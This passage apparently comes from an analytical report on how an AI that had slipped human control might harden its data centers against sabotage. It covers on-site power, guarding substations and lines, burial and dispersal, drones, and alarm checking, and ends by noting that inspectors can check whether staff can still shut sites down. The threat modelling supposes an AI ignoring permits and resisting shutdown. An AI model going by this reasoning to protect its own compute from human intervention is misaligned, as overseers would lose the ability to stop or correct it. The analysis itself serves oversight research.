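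| On-site gas power | Run without the grid | $2 billion to $4 billion per gigawatt of demand | 1 to 5 years | Needs fuel and parts |
| On-site solar and batteries | Run with little or no fuel | Several times as much as gas | 1 to 3 years, once proven | Needs a lot of land and sun |
| Underground data center | Protect computers from attack | Much more than a surface building | Several years | The heat has to get out |
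| Dispersed data centers | Lose less when one site fails | More land, staff and grid connections | 18 to 36 months per site | More sites to guard |
| Drones and sensors | Notice problems sooner | Hundreds to thousands of dollars each | Weeks to months | Someone has to respond |
| AI fault detection and repair planning | Shorten outages | Mostly software and compute | Months | Can't replace missing crews or parts |

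### Why lines are harder to guard than buildings

A substation is easier to guard than a power line. A kilometer of fence can enclose a fairly large substation, a few cameras can watch all of it, and a guard inside can reach any point within minutes. A power line can't be enclosed in the same way, and the nearest guard may be an hour's drive away.

The United States has about 55,000 substations and 450,000 miles (724,000 kilometers) of high-voltage lines, according to Auburn University. If every substation had a kilometer of fence, the lines would be 13 times as long as all the fences combined. Placing a guard post every five kilometers along the lines would require about 145,000 posts. Staffing them around the clock, at 4.2 people per post, would take roughly 600,000 guards.

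Pipelines, railways and roads are just as hard to guard. Utilities therefore save their heaviest protection for equipment that is slow to replace. For the lines, they rely on alternative routes and quick repairs, which works as long as repair crews are willing to come.

An AI might be able to afford to protect substations. At $5 million each, protecting 5% of the 55,000 substations would cost about $14 billion. Protecting all of them would cost $275 billion, somewhat more than Amazon plans to spend in 2026. But about 3,000 companies run the American power system, so an AI that controlled one utility could protect only a small part of the grid.

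Spare transformers help if attackers get past the fences. Fifty might cost $250 million, far less than a large data center costs. Getting them is much harder than paying for them, because the waits for new ones are long. An AI that stored one in ten of its new transformers would have a tenth fewer for connecting new chips.

### A power plant next to the data center

A data center with its own permanent power plant can keep running through a blackout for as long as the plant has fuel. In August, Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that American developers intended mainly for data centers. Only 16.9 gigawatts were under construction, and many of the other projects may never happen. More than half of the data center projects had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines.

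Very little of this capacity is running yet. Data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts that American data centers will have 3 gigawatts of on-site power by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 gigawatts a year later. American data centers used about 22 gigawatts on average in 2024, so most will still depend on the grid, although private plants may supply a larger share of the power at the newest AI sites.

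Off-grid gas plants are cheap compared with the chips they power. S&P Global (2026) puts the cost of an efficient gas plant at $2,293 per kilowatt. At that price, a plant for a 500-megawatt site would cost $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, including the extra capacity needed to run off-grid. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, estimates that building and equipping a 500-megawatt off-grid AI site would cost $25 billion to $30 billion, chips included. The gas plant would cost 5% to 8% as much.

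Reinhardt's design would get about 90% of its electricity from solar panels and the rest from gas. It would need roughly five million panels, covering almost 20 square miles, nearly the size of Manhattan. At S&P Global's prices, running a 627-megawatt data center on solar power alone would require about $3 billion of panels, plus $2.4 billion of batteries to cover 18 hours without sun. A 627-megawatt gas plant would cost $1.4 billion, before fuel.

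As of August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center that worked this way. The proposed tests start at one megawatt and grow to 100. At each size, the system has to run reliably for several months before engineers repeat the test with deliberate faults. A careful operator might therefore spend two years or more on testing before trusting the design at full size.

An AI operator with its own power plant depends on fuel and parts instead of the grid. A 500-megawatt gas plant burns roughly two million cubic meters of gas a day, so only a small reserve can be stored on site. The plant therefore needs a working pipeline and people to run it and produce the gas. If the plant could switch to diesel, it would burn about 85 road tankers of fuel a day. The plant also needs regular overhauls, with parts that few companies make.

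A site that disconnects from the grid could become easier to stop, because the grid can draw on hundreds of power plants and several kinds of fuel. Keeping the grid connection alongside its own power supply would be safer, though the owner would pay for both. Reinhardt's design would need only about a tenth as much gas, and if the gas stopped, the site could slow its chips in bad weather. But people would still have to replace batteries and other electrical equipment as they failed.

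Installing generators quickly can increase the dependence on fuel. Martos reports that the three leading turbine makers have waits of several years, so developers are turning to smaller engines, which arrive sooner but use more fuel for each unit of electricity. These engines make up nearly a quarter of the gas capacity planned for American data centers.

Ordinary planning decisions have already delayed some projects. Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt plant at one of OpenAI's planned data centers, which will probably miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, a Microsoft partner has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt plant. Governments can therefore lawfully influence how independent an AI's data centers become, though an AI that had taken control might ignore permits.

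### Burying data centers or spreading them out

Iran's attacks have led the UAE to reconsider one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers. The project will probably become a network of sites across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are also considering building some data centers underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Other likely changes include air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling.

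All this comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not find out how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. The $30 billion, one-gigawatt first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. Even a wealthy government worried about a recent war is therefore unlikely to move what it has already started building.

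Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leading data centers are too large and produce too much heat to put underground easily. A 500-megawatt site produces about 500 megawatts of heat. Removing that heat with air that warms by 10°C would take more than 40,000 cubic meters of air a second. Water warming by the same amount would take only about 12 cubic meters a second, so engineers could move the heat through pipes, but it would still have to leave the site. Burial is more practical for a small site that holds weights and backups than for most of an AI's computing.

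Spreading the project out would reduce the damage from any one attack but leave more to guard. A square campus of 26 square kilometers has a boundary of about 20 kilometers. Ten square sites with the same total area would each hold a tenth of the computing, but their boundaries would total about 64 kilometers. Each site would also need its own guards, technicians and grid connection.

### Watching for damage and planning repairs

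Utilities already use sensors to find faults, for example by measuring gases in a transformer's oil that can signal internal problems. HSToday recommends that utilities and data centers also share live measurements of voltage and frequency, so that each can quickly see a problem on the other's side. Companies hesitate to share such data because it can reveal confidential information, but an AI that controlled both the utility and the data center would not have to negotiate access to it.

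Drones could extend this monitoring to the lines. About 2,400 drones, each covering 300 kilometers a day, could fly over every high-voltage line in the United States daily. Most would find damage only after it had happened, but crews could start repairs sooner.

Drones are also a threat, and American law limits what a utility can do about them. NERC told Utility Dive that utilities use detection equipment near critical sites but can't act against a drone until it is safely on the ground. A December 2025 law gave state and local police more power to detect, track and stop dangerous drones. PNNL, a US national laboratory, advises operators to train staff to report unusual drones, work with the police and prepare a recovery plan. An AI might ignore the legal limits, but it would need defensive equipment that armies also want.

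A capable AI could be especially useful for checking alarms. If a million cameras each produced ten false alarms a day, and checking one took a copy of the AI a minute, about 7,000 copies would have to work nonstop. An AI with a million copies would need less than 1% of them for this, but one with only 10,000 left would need 70%. Simpler software could dismiss many of the alarms first, but it might dismiss some real ones too.

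Better planning can shorten the average outage without extra workers. Suppose one crew must repair two equally important sites, one needing one day of work and the other five. Starting with the short job brings the sites back after one day and six days, an average of 3.5 days. Starting with the long job raises the average to 5.5. Utilities already plan this way when they can, so an AI would gain most in a large emergency with hundreds of sites and constantly changing information.

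Finding faults faster helps less when the repair itself is slow. Someone still has to drive to the site, make it safe and do the work. If finding and fixing a fault normally takes four days, saving six hours of searching shortens the total by about 6%.

### Whether hardening would come in time

Protective measures can have a large combined effect even if each one is modest. In the earlier example, 20 disruptions a year each removed 0.5% of an AI's compute for half a year, for an average loss of 5%. Suppose guards prevented half of the disruptions, dispersal halved the share each one removed, and better planning cut restoration time by a quarter. The average loss would fall to

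5% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.9%.

The rapid growth of AI computing could also spread protection quickly, and an AI that waited could get it without asking. If total compute keeps tripling every year and companies harden every new site, hardened sites will hold two-thirds of the total one year after the first one opens, and almost nine-tenths after two years. Allowing for construction time, companies that changed their designs now could reach two-thirds in two and a half to four years.

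Companies are unlikely to harden every site, though, because delay is expensive. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. Opening a 500-megawatt site a year late would therefore cost $5 billion to $6 billion, about three times the price of its gas plant. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that defending AI projects against all their current weaknesses would take so much time and effort that it would badly hurt their owners' competitiveness. Companies will probably choose protections that also help them open sooner, such as private power, and put off those that cause delay.

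An AI that began hardening its sites only after open conflict broke out would be in a much worse position. It would need transformers, turbines and electricians for both defenses and repairs at the same time. If chip production had stopped, it would have few new sites to build and would have to add protection to old ones. If repairs took a little over five times as long because crews stayed away, the average loss in the example would return to 5%, despite all three improvements.

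The AI would also have to trust the people building its defenses, since careless or unwilling workers could build equipment that fails when needed. Defenses need upkeep too. If a million cameras lasted seven years each, someone would have to replace about 390 a day. So the claim that hardening will soon leave saboteurs no opportunity is fairly convincing if companies do most of the work before people lose control of the AI, but much less so if the AI has to do it afterward.

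People would probably notice large projects of this kind. Cleanview used satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines at two of xAI's sites, and developers usually have to apply for permits. But people couldn't infer an AI's aims from hardening alone, because ordinary operators have good reasons to do the same.

Most data centers that generate their own power do so to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found plans for 46 data centers with their own power plants, which together account for about 30% of all planned American data center capacity. The damage to Amazon's sites in the Gulf gives operators another reason. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the 20% of the Emirati campus it was expected to use. An expert quoted by IEEE Spectrum says attacks on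 energy infrastructure are also increasing in countries at peace.

People also build underground for reasons unrelated to AI. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai may bury parts of its new airport. *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (il Giornale, 2026) reports that Gulf countries were moving infrastructure underground well before the war because their cities were running out of space. A harmless AI advising a data center company might recommend many of the same protections as a hostile one.

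Inspectors could learn more by checking whether a site's staff and regulators can still shut it down than by looking for new walls or generators. If an AI tried to remove that ability, or hid what it was buying, officials would have a much better reason to investigate.
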